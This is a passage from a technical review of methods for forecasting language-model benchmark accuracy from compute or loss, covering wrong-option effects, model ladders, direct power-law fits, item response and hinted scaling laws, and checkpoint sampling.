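On several benchmarks, the probabilities of the correct and wrong options tended to rise together as compute increased. One likely reason is that a model learns the subject of a question, and the kind of phrase that could answer it, before it learns which answer is right. But for a given probability on the correct option, the probability on wrong ones could vary by many orders of magnitude.

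Weak models can favor a wrong option because they ignore part of the question. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an MMLU question that asks where the second law of thermodynamics says heat "doesn't flow from". On average, small models gave the most confidence to the option that would be right without the word "doesn't", and the least to the correct one. On a test made entirely of such negated questions, accuracy at first fell below chance as models grew, because they were getting better at answering the questions without the negation. A forecaster could not detect this from the correct option's log-likelihood alone.

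Accuracy and the likelihood of the correct answer can even support opposite conclusions. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and let them consult passages from a searchable store of text. The passages improved the likelihood of the correct answer most in small, lightly trained models, but improved accuracy most in larger, more thoroughly trained ones.

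The researchers also calculated a Brier score from each option's share of the probability to find where the reversal happened. On five of six multiple-choice benchmarks, the Brier score and the error rate agreed on whether model size and amount of training increased or reduced the benefit of retrieved text. The likelihood of the correct answer agreed with the error rate on only one. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reversal appears once the competing answers enter the calculation. Their result supports the mechanism using different models and a different question, although the experiment measured that benefit and not the benefit of scale alone.

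### Why averages and Brier scores don't solve the problem

How a model divides probability among the wrong options on each question can change its accuracy, even if the differences average out over a large test. Suppose two models both give the correct option a probability of 0.4 on every question. One always splits the other 0.6 evenly among three wrong options and scores 100%. The other always puts it all on a single wrong option, which is the first, second or third equally often across the test, and scores zero. Both models give each wrong option an average probability of 0.2, so a forecaster who knew only the averages, even exactly, couldn't tell which model would get which score.

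Schaeffer and colleagues argue that accuracy has to be predicted question by question. Random errors cancel when a score is an average of the predicted quantities, but accuracy depends on which option the model rates most likely on each question. If the correct option's lead in log-likelihood is normally distributed across questions, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the model gets 69% of them right. With the same mean and a standard deviation of 0.25, it gets 98% right.

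Although this argument rules out a forecast based on average probabilities, average accuracy on the whole test can still follow a smooth, predictable curve if the spread of leads changes steadily with scale. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) reports such a curve between loss and the error rate averaged over many tasks. Single tasks are less regular. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found a close fit to a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases.

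The Brier score removes the sharp cut-off between narrowly wrong and narrowly right answers, but it still depends on how the remaining share is divided among the wrong options. If the correct option of four has a share of 0.4, the score can range from 0.48 to 0.72. Rescaling the options' probabilities into shares also discards their absolute size, which the Brier score can't recover. It can't distinguish a correct option with probability 0.02 from one with probability 0.04 if both have a share of 0.4.

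In the earlier *Mirage* paper, replacing accuracy with the Brier score made jumps in LaMDA's results disappear. A score can produce a smoother curve for a whole test and still be weakly related to compute on individual questions.

### Forecasting the wrong options too

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a separate trend to the probability of every wrong option on every question. A forecaster could then predict where the correct option would become more probable than any wrong one. They leave this to future work and don't know whether such trends would extrapolate, given how widely the probabilities vary.

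A small error in these trends can greatly change the amount of compute predicted for the correct option to catch up with a wrong one. Suppose the correct option trails by 1 in log-likelihood, and each tenfold increase in compute is predicted to raise it by 2 and the wrong option by 1.5. The gap would close by 0.5 per tenfold increase, so the correct option would catch up after a hundredfold increase. If it actually gains 1.75, one eighth less than predicted, the gap closes half as fast and catching up takes a 10,000-fold increase. A test of 1,000 four-option questions would need 4,000 of these trends, each fitted to a handful of small models. Errors on separate questions might partly cancel in the total score, but an error shared by all of them, such as a bend in the trends at larger scale, would not.

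In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) ran a related test but did not extrapolate the options separately. They trained models with 4 million to 1 billion parameters on 25 collections of text and tried to predict which collection in each pair would give the better 1-billion-parameter model. Some of their scores used only the probability of the correct option or the total probability of all options. Others penalised probability on wrong options, as the share does.

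At small scales, the scores without a penalty predicted the winner at least as well as the others, and they did better on five of ten tasks. Within about a factor of ten of the target's compute, accuracy and the scores with a penalty tended to predict it better. So the wrong options carry information needed to predict accuracy, but measurements on very small models may be too noisy to provide it. This makes the proposed remedy less promising, because it would have to start from those measurements, though a trend fitted to them might provide more information than a single score.

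Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, also make a prediction for every question, but they don't give each wrong option its own trend. They borrow item response theory, which designers of school and university exams use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the expected score of model $i$ on question $j$ is

$$\sigma\left(d_j(\theta_i - z_j)\right), \qquad \theta_i \approx a\log C_i + b$$

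Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $C_i$ is its training compute, $z_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $d_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Once the researchers have calibrated the questions on existing models, they can estimate a new model's ability from about 50 questions per benchmark.

The formula needs far fewer constants than fitting a separate trend to every answer option, but its curve for each question can only rise or only fall as ability grows. It therefore can't describe the heat-flow question, where models first move towards a tempting wrong answer and later away from it.

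### Few questions, uneven difficulty and a high floor

A benchmark score would be less regular than pretraining loss even without wrong answer options, partly because it averages over far fewer samples. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of 3, its average over 10 million independent tokens has a standard error of about 0.001. Neighbouring tokens are related, so the real error is larger, but still small. Accuracy near 50% on a test of 500 questions has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Training adds further variation. In *DataDecide*, the standard deviation between repeated runs of the same 1-billion-parameter model reached 2 points on most tasks for some text collections.

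Adding more questions to a benchmark wouldn't remove every irregularity in how accuracy changes. Pretraining loss combines thousands of skills into one smooth curve, but a benchmark may test only one. If models learn that skill abruptly, accuracy will still jump on a longer test.

A finer score can help with the noise. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared each benchmark's usual score with bits per byte on the correct answer. Switching to bits per byte raised the signal-to-noise ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. On 90.0% of benchmarks, bits per byte from small models were better than the usual scores at identifying the stronger of two larger models. Bits per byte reduced the error of scaling-law predictions at 13 billion parameters on 73.3% of benchmarks, so a more precise measurement doesn't always make a trend easier to extend.

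Accuracy also rises more gradually when a benchmark mixes easy and hard questions. Suppose that, in the formula from item response theory, ability rises by 1 for each tenfold increase in compute and $d = 4$ for every question. If all the questions have a difficulty of 3, accuracy rises from 2% at ability 2 to 98% at ability 4. If their difficulties are spread evenly over 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, it rises only from 30% to 70% over the same range. Forecasters can't tell which of these curves to expect unless they can estimate how hard the remaining questions are.

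Correct guesses make early gains especially hard to detect on multiple-choice tests. A model that knows 1% of the answers and guesses evenly on the rest scores 25.75% on four-option questions, and detecting the extra 0.75 points at two standard errors takes about 13,000 questions. On a written test where guessing earned nothing, about 300 questions would probably be enough for the model to get at least one right. Real models may also guess unevenly and score below 25% on questions with a tempting wrong option, which can hide gains on other questions in the same test.

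#### Raising small models off the floor with hints

Test scores can't fall below zero, so when a series of models all score zero, a forecaster has no trend to extend. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the same questions easier. The researchers show the model part of a worked solution, show it a solution with some words hidden, or let a stronger model influence each token it writes. A hint level $H$ sets the amount of help, and $H = 0$ is the original test.

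In Delphi, a series of open models trained with between $3 \times 10^{18}$ and $10^{23}$ operations, GSM8K scores stay at the noise floor until about $10^{22}$ operations. When half the words of the solution are visible to the model, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ operations scores above 7%.

The researchers then fit one curve to all hint levels at once. Apart from constants for the lowest and highest possible scores, it is

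$$\sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

Scores on easy versions of the test show how accuracy changes with compute, and setting $H = 0$ gives the forecast for the real test. The method predicted the largest Delphi model's GSM8K score of 25.9% to within 3 percentage points, using models with at most a thousandth of its compute. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, the method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

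These are some of the better results for scores that start near zero, but the forecasts weren't fully blind, because van Adrichem and colleagues chose the form of the curve after examining results that included the larger models. The 3-point result also used a stronger model that could see the solutions, and such help isn't available for a capability that no existing model has and no person has written down. The method also assumes that a given amount of help is equivalent to the same increase in compute at every scale, which was closer to true for some model families and benchmarks than for others.

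### Why the result may not carry over to written answers

Schaeffer and colleagues studied only multiple-choice tests scored by likelihood. For written answers, the effect of wrong alternatives depends on how the evaluator gets the answer from the model. Suppose the correct answer is a single token with probability 0.4. If the evaluator samples from the model's unchanged probabilities, the pass rate is 0.4 regardless of how the other 0.6 is divided. If the evaluator always takes the most likely token, the wrong alternatives matter again, and they now include every other token in the vocabulary. The answer is then right if the 0.6 is spread thinly across many tokens and wrong if it is all on one.

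This gives sampled pass rates an advantage, but they are still hard to forecast. In the Pythia experiments, which sampled from unchanged probabilities, forecasts from compute were reliable only within about a factor of 100. But pass rates closely tracked the likelihood of the reference solutions. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues note that the reason isn't obvious, because a problem has a vast number of possible solutions and the reference is only one. They tested only one model family, so the relation may not hold for others.

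In *DataDecide*, Magnusson and colleagues used the likelihood that small models assigned to reference programs to predict which text collections would give larger models higher accuracy. They got about 80% of comparisons right on two coding benchmarks where small models' accuracy had been almost no help. Switching from accuracy to likelihood barely helped on two mathematics benchmarks. But on those benchmarks they correctly predicted comparisons of the larger models' likelihoods more than 80% of the time, so the forecasts failed at the step from likelihood to solved problems.

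## Forecasting benchmark scores from loss or compute

Developers can forecast a benchmark score in two ways. The two-stage method first forecasts a loss, which usually follows a regular law, and then converts the loss into a score. The direct method fits a curve to the scores of small models and extends it to larger ones. Researchers disagree about which method is more accurate and about how many benchmarks are regular enough for either to work.

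### Going through the loss

In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the two-stage route to forecast the benchmark scores of two open OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters and about 4 trillion training tokens, the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens. They first trained a model ladder, a set of 16 small models with the same architecture and data mix as the targets. The ladder had four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The whole ladder took less than 1% of the compute of the two targets.

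The first stage forecasts the task loss, which is the loss on a benchmark's correct answers in bits per byte. It borrows the formula in model size and training data that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to pretraining loss, with separate constants for each benchmark. The second stage converts this loss, $L$, into accuracy with a sigmoid:

$$\text{Acc}(L) = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L - L_0)}} + b$$

The constant $a$ is negative, so accuracy is close to $b$ when the loss is low and falls to about $a + b$, roughly the chance level, when the loss is high. $L_0$ is the loss at the midpoint, and $k$ sets the curve's steepness.

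One advantage of this method is that every checkpoint of every small model provides a loss-accuracy pair. Bhagia and colleagues fitted each sigmoid to about 1,400 pairs and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, which keeps the curve plausible when no small model does well.

The table shows how the two stages contributed to the errors for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure is a percentage of the true value. Winogrande tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to.

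| Test | Error in the loss forecast | Error of the sigmoid, given the real loss | Error of the whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% |
| ARC Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% |
| Winogrande | 4.5% | 23.7% | 8.9% |

On four of the eight main tests, the whole forecast came within about 2 points of the actual accuracy for both target models. On ARC Challenge, the forecast was 10 points too low for one model and 11 points too low for the other. The average error over the eight tests was 3.8 points for the smaller target model and 4.2 for the larger.

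Bhagia and colleagues left Winogrande out of the eight because they considered it too noisy. Its two errors partly cancelled, which shows that a fairly good final forecast can come from a bad sigmoid.

The researchers also looked for a way to tell in advance which forecasts to trust. They measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten checkpoints of the largest ladder model, and found that this fluctuation had a correlation of 0.82 with the sigmoid's error. Most of this correlation comes from Winogrande. For the other nine tests in their table, it is only about 0.33.

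### Where an error in the loss does most damage

At its midpoint, the sigmoid has a slope of $|a|k/4$. A small error in the loss therefore matters most on a test with a large $k$, and most of all halfway up the climb. For HellaSwag, Bhagia and colleagues fitted $a = -0.73$, $k = 12.74$, $L_0 = 0.77$ and $b = 0.99$. Here is what happens on that curve when the first stage forecasts a loss 3% too high:

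| True loss | True accuracy | Forecast accuracy | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 29.7% | 28.6% | −1.1 |
| 0.85 | 45.4% | 41.1% | −4.3 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 57.2% | −5.3 |
| 0.65 | 86.0% | 83.1% | −2.9 |
| 0.55 | 94.8% | 93.9% | −0.9 |

The same 3% error in the loss forecast produces an accuracy error five times as large in the middle of the climb as at either end. CommonsenseQA has a much gentler curve ($k = 2.21$), which is why its accuracy forecast missed by only 4.2% even though its loss forecast missed by 11.7%. A capability jump has a steep curve by definition, so a forecaster needs the most precise loss prediction where the score changes fastest.

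Bhagia and colleagues tried to improve the second stage by using task cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct option's share of the probability across all the options. It predicted accuracy better than the ordinary task loss when its actual value was known, but it made the whole forecast worse because its values fall in a very narrow range. On PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, a cross-entropy of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to 83% accuracy. An error of 0.6% in the first stage grew to 2.9% in the second.

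They also tried ordinary loss on web text from C4, a public collection. Averaging the errors they report for the eight tests gives:

| Loss used in between | Average error, 7-billion target | Average error, 13-billion target |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | 3.8 points | 4.2 points |
| Task cross-entropy | 5.1 points | 5.3 points |
| Loss on web text | 2.0 points | 3.5 points |

Web-text loss had the lowest average error, but Bhagia and colleagues recommend task loss for two sensible reasons. Task loss did better on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have more than 10,000 questions each, while OpenBookQA has only 500. The researchers also expect a general loss to work less well on tests whose subject is far from ordinary web text.

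### Scores that are still at chance

All these forecasts score the full text of each answer option, a format in which small models beat chance. When models must instead choose the letter of an option listed in the prompt, the ladder models mostly score near chance, so their scores can't be used to fit the second stage.

Bhagia and colleagues tested the two large models in the lettered format throughout training. Accuracy stayed at chance at first, then rose rapidly on all the tests at once, at around step 70,000 for the smaller target and step 20,000 for the larger. Based on the batch sizes, both jumps came at roughly $1.2$ to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations. The largest ladder model had used about a sixth of that, $2 \times 10^{21}$. Two runs are too few to establish a threshold in compute, but they show how a ladder can end just below a jump without any sign that one is coming.

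To forecast the final MMLU score in this format, the researchers fitted the sigmoid to the target models' own checkpoints after the jump. The errors were 0.3 and 0.4 points. By then the smaller target was about halfway through its training and the larger a quarter of the way, so the fit forecast only how the score would continue to rise.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) apply the same restriction in FLP, their method from *Scaling Laws for Predicting Downstream Performance in LLMs*. FLP forecasts general pretraining loss from compute, then maps the loss to a score using only results from after what they call the "emergent phase". Using models of up to 3 billion parameters, they forecast the scores of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters with error margins of 5% and 10% respectively. These forecasts were much more accurate than those from a curve fitted directly to compute.

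A second version, FLP-M, handles changes in the training mix. It forecasts separate losses for general text and code, because two models can have the same average loss while one is much better at code. A small neural network then converts the two losses into a benchmark score. The forecasts were within 10% on most benchmarks for models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta extrapolated much further, over four orders of magnitude, from small models trained with up to $10^{22}$ operations, and only slightly underestimated the largest Llama 3 model's performance. However, Meta also used older, more heavily trained models to fit the relation between likelihood and accuracy. The upper part of the curve therefore came partly from models that could already do the task, which a developer forecasting a wholly new capability would not have.

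### Skipping the loss

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that developers can predict accuracy from compute without forecasting a loss first. Their formula has two constants for each benchmark:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

$Q$ is accuracy and $C$ is training compute. The curve has the same shape as PassUntil's task scaling law, with compute in place of model size. It can bend upward at low accuracy and flatten at high accuracy, as benchmark scores often do.

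Because $Q$ starts at zero in this formula, the researchers rescale multiple-choice scores so that chance becomes zero:

$$Q' = \frac{Q - Q_{\text{random}}}{1 - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

They estimate $Q_{\text{random}}$ from the average score of ten tiny models.

For example, models might score 40% on a four-option test with $10^{20}$ operations and 55% with $10^{21}$. The rescaled scores are 0.2 and 0.4, and their negative logarithms are 1.61 and 0.92, so ten times the compute multiplies the negative logarithm by 0.57. If another tenfold increase has the same effect, the negative logarithm falls to 0.52, which converts back to a score of about 70%.

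#### Why the ratio of tokens to parameters has to stay fixed

A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly can get different scores from the same compute. Krajewski and colleagues therefore fit the basic formula only to models with 20 training tokens per parameter. With $D = 20N$, the approximation $C \approx 6ND$ becomes $C \approx 120N^2$, so each amount of compute corresponds to one model size and one amount of data.

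For other ratios they use

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

This resembles the loss law without the irreducible term, because they assume that a model with unlimited compute would score 100%. They tested it on runs held out of the fit, which had either the most compute or the highest ratio, 160 tokens per parameter. The average error was 1.8 points.

#### How well the direct formula extrapolates

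The researchers trained 130 models, the largest with 17 billion parameters and about 350 billion training tokens, and tested them on twelve benchmarks. For the main extrapolation test at the fixed ratio, they fitted the two-constant formula to models trained with at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 points and was largest on GSM8K, at 5.6 points. A more flexible curve with a bend in it had an average error of 2.5 points.

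They then compared the direct route with two-stage fits to their own models. The direct formula had an average error of 1.5 points, against 4.7 for a two-stage fit with a sigmoid and 4.4 for one with a straight line. (The direct formula's average is lower here than in the main test. It closely matches its average on the six multiple-choice benchmarks, so the comparison probably leaves out the written answers.)

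Krajewski and colleagues attribute the two-stage method's worse extrapolation to compounding errors, since the second stage magnifies mistakes in the first. They add that two-stage fits often extrapolated worse despite matching the small models better. In their averages, however, the sigmoid version of the two-stage method had the worse fit, explaining 97.4% of the variation in the data used for fitting, compared with 98.6% for the direct formula. Part of the gap in extrapolation may therefore come from a poorer initial fit.

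Bhagia and colleagues had reached the opposite conclusion about the direct route. When they merged their two stages into one formula, the error rose on four of eight tests, and on CommonsenseQA the fitted curve did not vary with model size. But they were fitting seven constants to only 16 finished models, while Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to a much larger set. The studies are better evidence about how many constants a given amount of data can support than about whether predicting loss first is useful.

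The direct formula also works only when scores are clearly above chance. The researchers excluded runs that scored less than 5 points above chance because those scores were too noisy, and they report that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differs between tasks. The training data also matters. When they trained on C4 alone, general knowledge scores still followed the formula, but code and mathematics scores stayed at chance.

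#### Adding repeated attempts

For programming tests, Krajewski and colleagues extended the formula to pass@k. With $Q$ now standing for pass@k, their equation is equivalent to

$$-\log Q = A\,C^{\alpha}\,k^{\beta + \delta\log C}$$

This version reverses the sign of $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ is negative when compute helps. For a fixed training budget, $-\log Q$ is a power law in $k$. The constant $\delta$ lets the benefit of extra attempts depend on the model's training, and the measured $-\log Q$ fell faster with $k$ for models trained with more compute.

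Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to HumanEval results with at most 32 attempts and at most $6 \times 10^{21}$ operations. On the remaining results, its average error was 2.8 points. The same formula covers every number of attempts $k$, whereas the earlier study of Pythia models allowed separate constants for each $k$. A developer could use it to estimate whether more training compute or more attempts would raise the pass rate more, although they leave that comparison to later work.

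### Grouping questions by how their difficulty changes

A single curve for a whole benchmark hides differences between its questions. As in OpenAI's HumanEval forecast, averaging logarithms over easy and hard questions also implies a lower pass rate than the ordinary average. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, reduce this mismatch by grouping questions on which models improve in similar ways. Their method, clustering on difficulty, has four steps:

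1. Sample 100 answers to each question from each small model, and list the question's pass rates in order of model size.
2. Group questions with similar lists, keeping each group narrow but large enough to average out noise.
3. Fit a curve to each group, discard groups whose curves look too flat or unreliable, and extend the rest to the target model.
4. Convert the predicted score on the remaining questions into a score on the whole benchmark.

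The curve for each group is

$$y(C) = g + (1-g)e^{-aC^{-b} - c}$$

where $g$ is the score from guessing and $c$ keeps the curve from reaching 100% if the questions have errors or the data lacks the necessary facts. Xu and colleagues derive this formula from the loss law and add a correction for the variation within a group. They give the correction as $\sigma^2/2\mu$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the loss. A second-order expansion of the exponential gives $e^{-\mu}\sigma^2/2$ instead. The case for grouping survives, because both expressions shrink to zero as the questions in a group become equally hard.

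The researchers forecast the benchmark scores of a model with 70 billion parameters from eight smaller models, the smallest with 122 million. The average error across eight benchmarks was 1.55 points, and the largest was 2.68, on GSM8K. In the same comparison, the average error was 5.29 points for a two-stage forecast and 3.10 for a direct exponential curve. These results support forecasting scores directly, for a larger target model than Krajewski and colleagues used.

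The forecast error depends heavily on how the groups are formed. Four other grouping methods gave average errors between about 2.5 and 3.4 points, close to the simple direct curve's error. Xu and colleagues compared all five methods on the 70-billion-parameter model they were forecasting, so the 1.55 figure benefits somewhat from choosing the best. When they reused their groups for a model with a different architecture, the average error was 3.11 points and the worst was 8.11.

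The fourth step matters most for capability jumps. On BBH, a collection of hard BIG-Bench tasks, only 53% of the questions were in groups that the researchers could extrapolate. To cover the rest, they used existing models to fit a smooth curve relating the score on the usable questions to the score on the full test. For many tests, the reference can be a strong outside model such as Qwen2-72B. The forecast for questions that small models never solve therefore relies on other models having solved them, and on the new model solving them in about the same proportion to the easier ones. The method can predict when a developer will catch up with an existing model, but it is much less useful for questions that no model has solved.

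### Letting a neural network learn the curve

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains NeuNeu, a small network with 19.5 million parameters, to extend a model's accuracy curve instead of using a formula. Its inputs are the accuracies measured so far, the amount of training between them, and the probabilities the model assigns to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. Keeping the token probabilities separate preserves differences that an average loss would hide. NeuNeu then predicts a range of likely accuracies at a chosen later point in training.

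The researchers trained NeuNeu on 144 runs from the DataDecide collection, which cover six model sizes and 24 training corpora. With 66 benchmark tasks per run, that gave 9,504 accuracy curves. They then used it to forecast the rest of new runs from the first 20%.

The reported 44% improvement is a reduction in mean absolute error, averaged over 66 tasks, from 3.56 percentage points of accuracy with logistic scaling laws to 1.99 with NeuNeu. The logistic laws had an unfair advantage because the researchers gave them the true later loss instead of a forecast. But they were also at a large disadvantage because each used one curve per task for all models, so it couldn't adjust to the early scores of the run it was forecasting.

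That disadvantage seems to account for most of the gap. A version of NeuNeu that saw only past accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement. Token probabilities supplied the other 10%, or about 0.16 points. An average loss brought no benefit over the accuracies alone.

NeuNeu also correctly predicted which of two runs would finish with the higher score 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the logistic laws. Its predicted ranges were meant to contain 80% of the real scores and contained 77.6%. It kept its lead on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters, a model with a different architecture, and 13 tasks left out of its training.

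These forecasts use the first fifth of a run to predict the rest of it, so a developer can't use them to predict what a larger model will do before training starts. Hu, Pan and colleagues also tested only classification tasks. If a score is still at chance after the first fifth of a run, its history contains little information about a later jump, and NeuNeu has to rely on token probabilities and patterns learned from other runs.

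### How many tasks follow a regular trend

The forecasts above mostly concern popular benchmarks on which small models make some progress. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at a wider set. They took 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* and plotted each score against pretraining loss. Only 18 tasks, or 39%, closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They sorted the other 28 into five categories:

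- **Inverse:** scores get worse as the loss improves.
- **Nonmonotonic:** scores change direction along the way.
- **Noisy:** scores improve, but with large fluctuations.
- **Trendless:** scores show no clear relation to loss.
- **Breakthrough:** scores stay flat and then rise steeply.

The text used to measure loss can also change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models pretrained on C4 with models pretrained on RedPajama, another large corpus. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, the RedPajama models scored higher at a given loss when loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models scored higher when it was measured on a collection of computer code. On HellaSwag, the two groups followed the same curve of score against loss with one validation corpus and different curves with the other.

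The researchers acknowledge that they relied on models from two existing projects, which may share unknown biases. They also say their result reflects current practice, which better methods could improve. The study is also limited because they classified trends in complete results and didn't test how well the weaker models' results could forecast the strongest models' results. A task that misses their standard can still be predictable, because a breakthrough curve may be a sigmoid, which is the shape that two-stage methods fit. Results from small models can also meet the standard even if the trend changes at larger scales.

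### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *Small-Scale Experiments* that pretraining loss is a good guide to capabilities when the pretraining data stays the same. Models with the same loss should then have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, architecture or training settings. They call this the perplexity-capability correspondence (perplexity is the exponential of the loss).

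This condition addresses the reversal on CoQA, where the models were trained on different corpora, but not the 39% tally. If every model with a loss of 2.5 fails a task and every model with a loss of 2.4 solves it, loss corresponds perfectly to performance, but the jump is still sudden. *Small-Scale Experiments* accepts this. Its advice is for researchers comparing two designs, who can choose the one that reaches a given loss with less compute without knowing which abilities come with that loss.

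The evidence for the correspondence is weaker than the claim. *Small-Scale Experiments* relies mainly on *LLMs on the Line* (2025), which found that one loss predicts another through a power law across architectures and training settings. But that paper used test loss as a stand-in for benchmark performance. The law held even for a model that never beat chance on ARC Challenge, so it doesn't show when accuracy will rise. Lourie, Cho and colleagues also compared two kinds of transformer themselves and found that, on several tests, accuracy followed the same trend against loss for both. However, they chose tests on which small models already show progress, which leaves out the difficult cases.

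Even models trained on the same data can score differently at the same loss. Xu and colleagues found that smaller models could outscore larger ones at the same training loss on C-Eval, a knowledge test. On GSM8K, again at the same training loss, models trained with a constant learning rate (the size of each update to the weights) did better than models whose rate gradually fell. In the lettered version of MMLU, the two OLMo 2 targets followed different curves of accuracy against task loss, so Bhagia and colleagues had to fit each one separately. For similar designs trained on the same data, loss is a good first approximation of ability, but these results don't support treating it as an exact measure.

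*Small-Scale Experiments* explains more convincingly why the first stage of a forecast can fail. Very small models are sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. The researchers saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings per model size, but obtained an accurate one with 256. Separate samples of 128 runs still gave very different estimates of the irreducible loss. The fitted curves agreed near the data but diverged at larger scales, where the irreducible loss makes up most of the total loss.

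### Where the disagreements come from

Task choice explains much of the contrast between errors of 2 points and a tally of 39%. Bhagia and colleagues left out Winogrande and BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, because both were noisy. Krajewski and colleagues used twelve popular benchmarks, while the 46 tasks in the tally include many less widely used ones. Small differences in how a task is set up can matter too. CommonsenseQA scores were nonmonotonic in the models behind the tally but regular in DataDecide, and the two projects used different numbers of answer options, among other differences.

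The range of scale affects both kinds of result. BoolQ looked trendless in DataDecide because the models covered a narrow range of loss, and a trend appeared among models with a wider range. Forecast errors also depend on the distance to the target:

| Forecast | Distance beyond the data used | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Model ladder, 7-billion target | About 80 times the compute of the largest ladder model | 3.8 points |
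| Model ladder, 13-billion target | About 200 times | 4.2 points |
| Direct formula, twelve benchmarks | Up to 6.7 times the compute | 2.0 points |
| NeuNeu | Up to 5 times as far into the same run | 2.0 points |

The ladder's larger errors therefore don't prove that its method is worse. The distance of extrapolation also affects the error within a single study. When Bhagia and colleagues cut the ladder's compute to 0.1% of the smaller target's, the error on MMLU grew from 1.3% to about 12%. When they used the full ladder to forecast a model with 32 billion parameters, the forecasts were within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa, a test about social situations, but the errors were larger overall.

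The remaining disagreements are about what counts as success. In the tally, a task counts as a success only if its scores follow one particular shape, while the forecasters need only a small error at the target. Some report that error in points and others as a percentage of the score, and the choice can reverse which of two forecasts looks more accurate. For example, Krajewski and colleagues missed by 1.5 points (13% of the score) on LBPP, a programming test, and by 3.0 points (4%) on HellaSwag.

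When a capability appears suddenly, an error in predicting when it will appear may matter more than an error in the predicted score. On the HellaSwag curve, a loss forecast 3% too high at the midpoint makes the predicted score about 5 points too low. With Bhagia and colleagues' fitted constants and 20 tokens per parameter, the same error roughly doubles the predicted compute needed to reach the midpoint.

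## Evaluating many checkpoints and many training seeds

Researchers who test only finished models can't tell when in training a capability appeared. Testing checkpoints shows when a score rose, and repeating the run with other seeds shows how much that timing varies by chance.

### Choosing which checkpoints to save

Much of this work uses the Pythia models. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe 154 checkpoints per model. They saved the untrained weights, then steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so the number of tokens between two late checkpoints is

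$$1{,}000 \times 1{,}024 \times 2{,}048 = 2{,}097{,}152{,}000$$

If a model fails a task at one late checkpoint and passes at the next, we can't tell from the saved weights whether the change took all 2.1 billion tokens between the checkpoints or a single step of 2.1 million.

The same gap matters more early in training than late:

| Neighbouring checkpoints | Tokens between them | Increase in training so far |
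|---|---|---|
| Steps 256 and 512 | 0.5 billion | 100% |
| Steps 512 and 1,000 | 1.0 billion | 95% |
| Steps 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.1 billion | 100% |
| Steps 10,000 and 11,000 | 2.1 billion | 10% |
| Steps 142,000 and 143,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |

Doubling the step number works well at the start of training, when models change quickly and the gaps are still short, and even spacing works well late in training. Between step 512 and a few thousand, however, the checkpoints are too far apart for how much the models change. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) found in *PolyPythias* that small Pythia models begin to give non-random answers at around step 1,000. Saving each checkpoint at a step number 10% higher than the last would cover the whole run with no more than about 125 checkpoints and time every event to within 10%.

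A developer who finds a jump between two widely spaced checkpoints can also restart training from the earlier one and save weights more often. Biderman and colleagues published their training code and the exact order of the data, so outsiders can do this too. They retrained the last 7% and 21% of some runs to see how changing the pronouns in the training text affected gender bias.

### Finding the first success

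Testing all 154 checkpoints of 50 runs would take 7,700 evaluations. If a model never loses a skill once it has learned it, binary search finds the first success with far fewer:

1. Test the final checkpoint. If the model fails, record that it didn't learn the skill.
2. If it passes, test the checkpoint in the middle of the list.
3. If the model passes there, search the earlier half. If it fails, search the later half.
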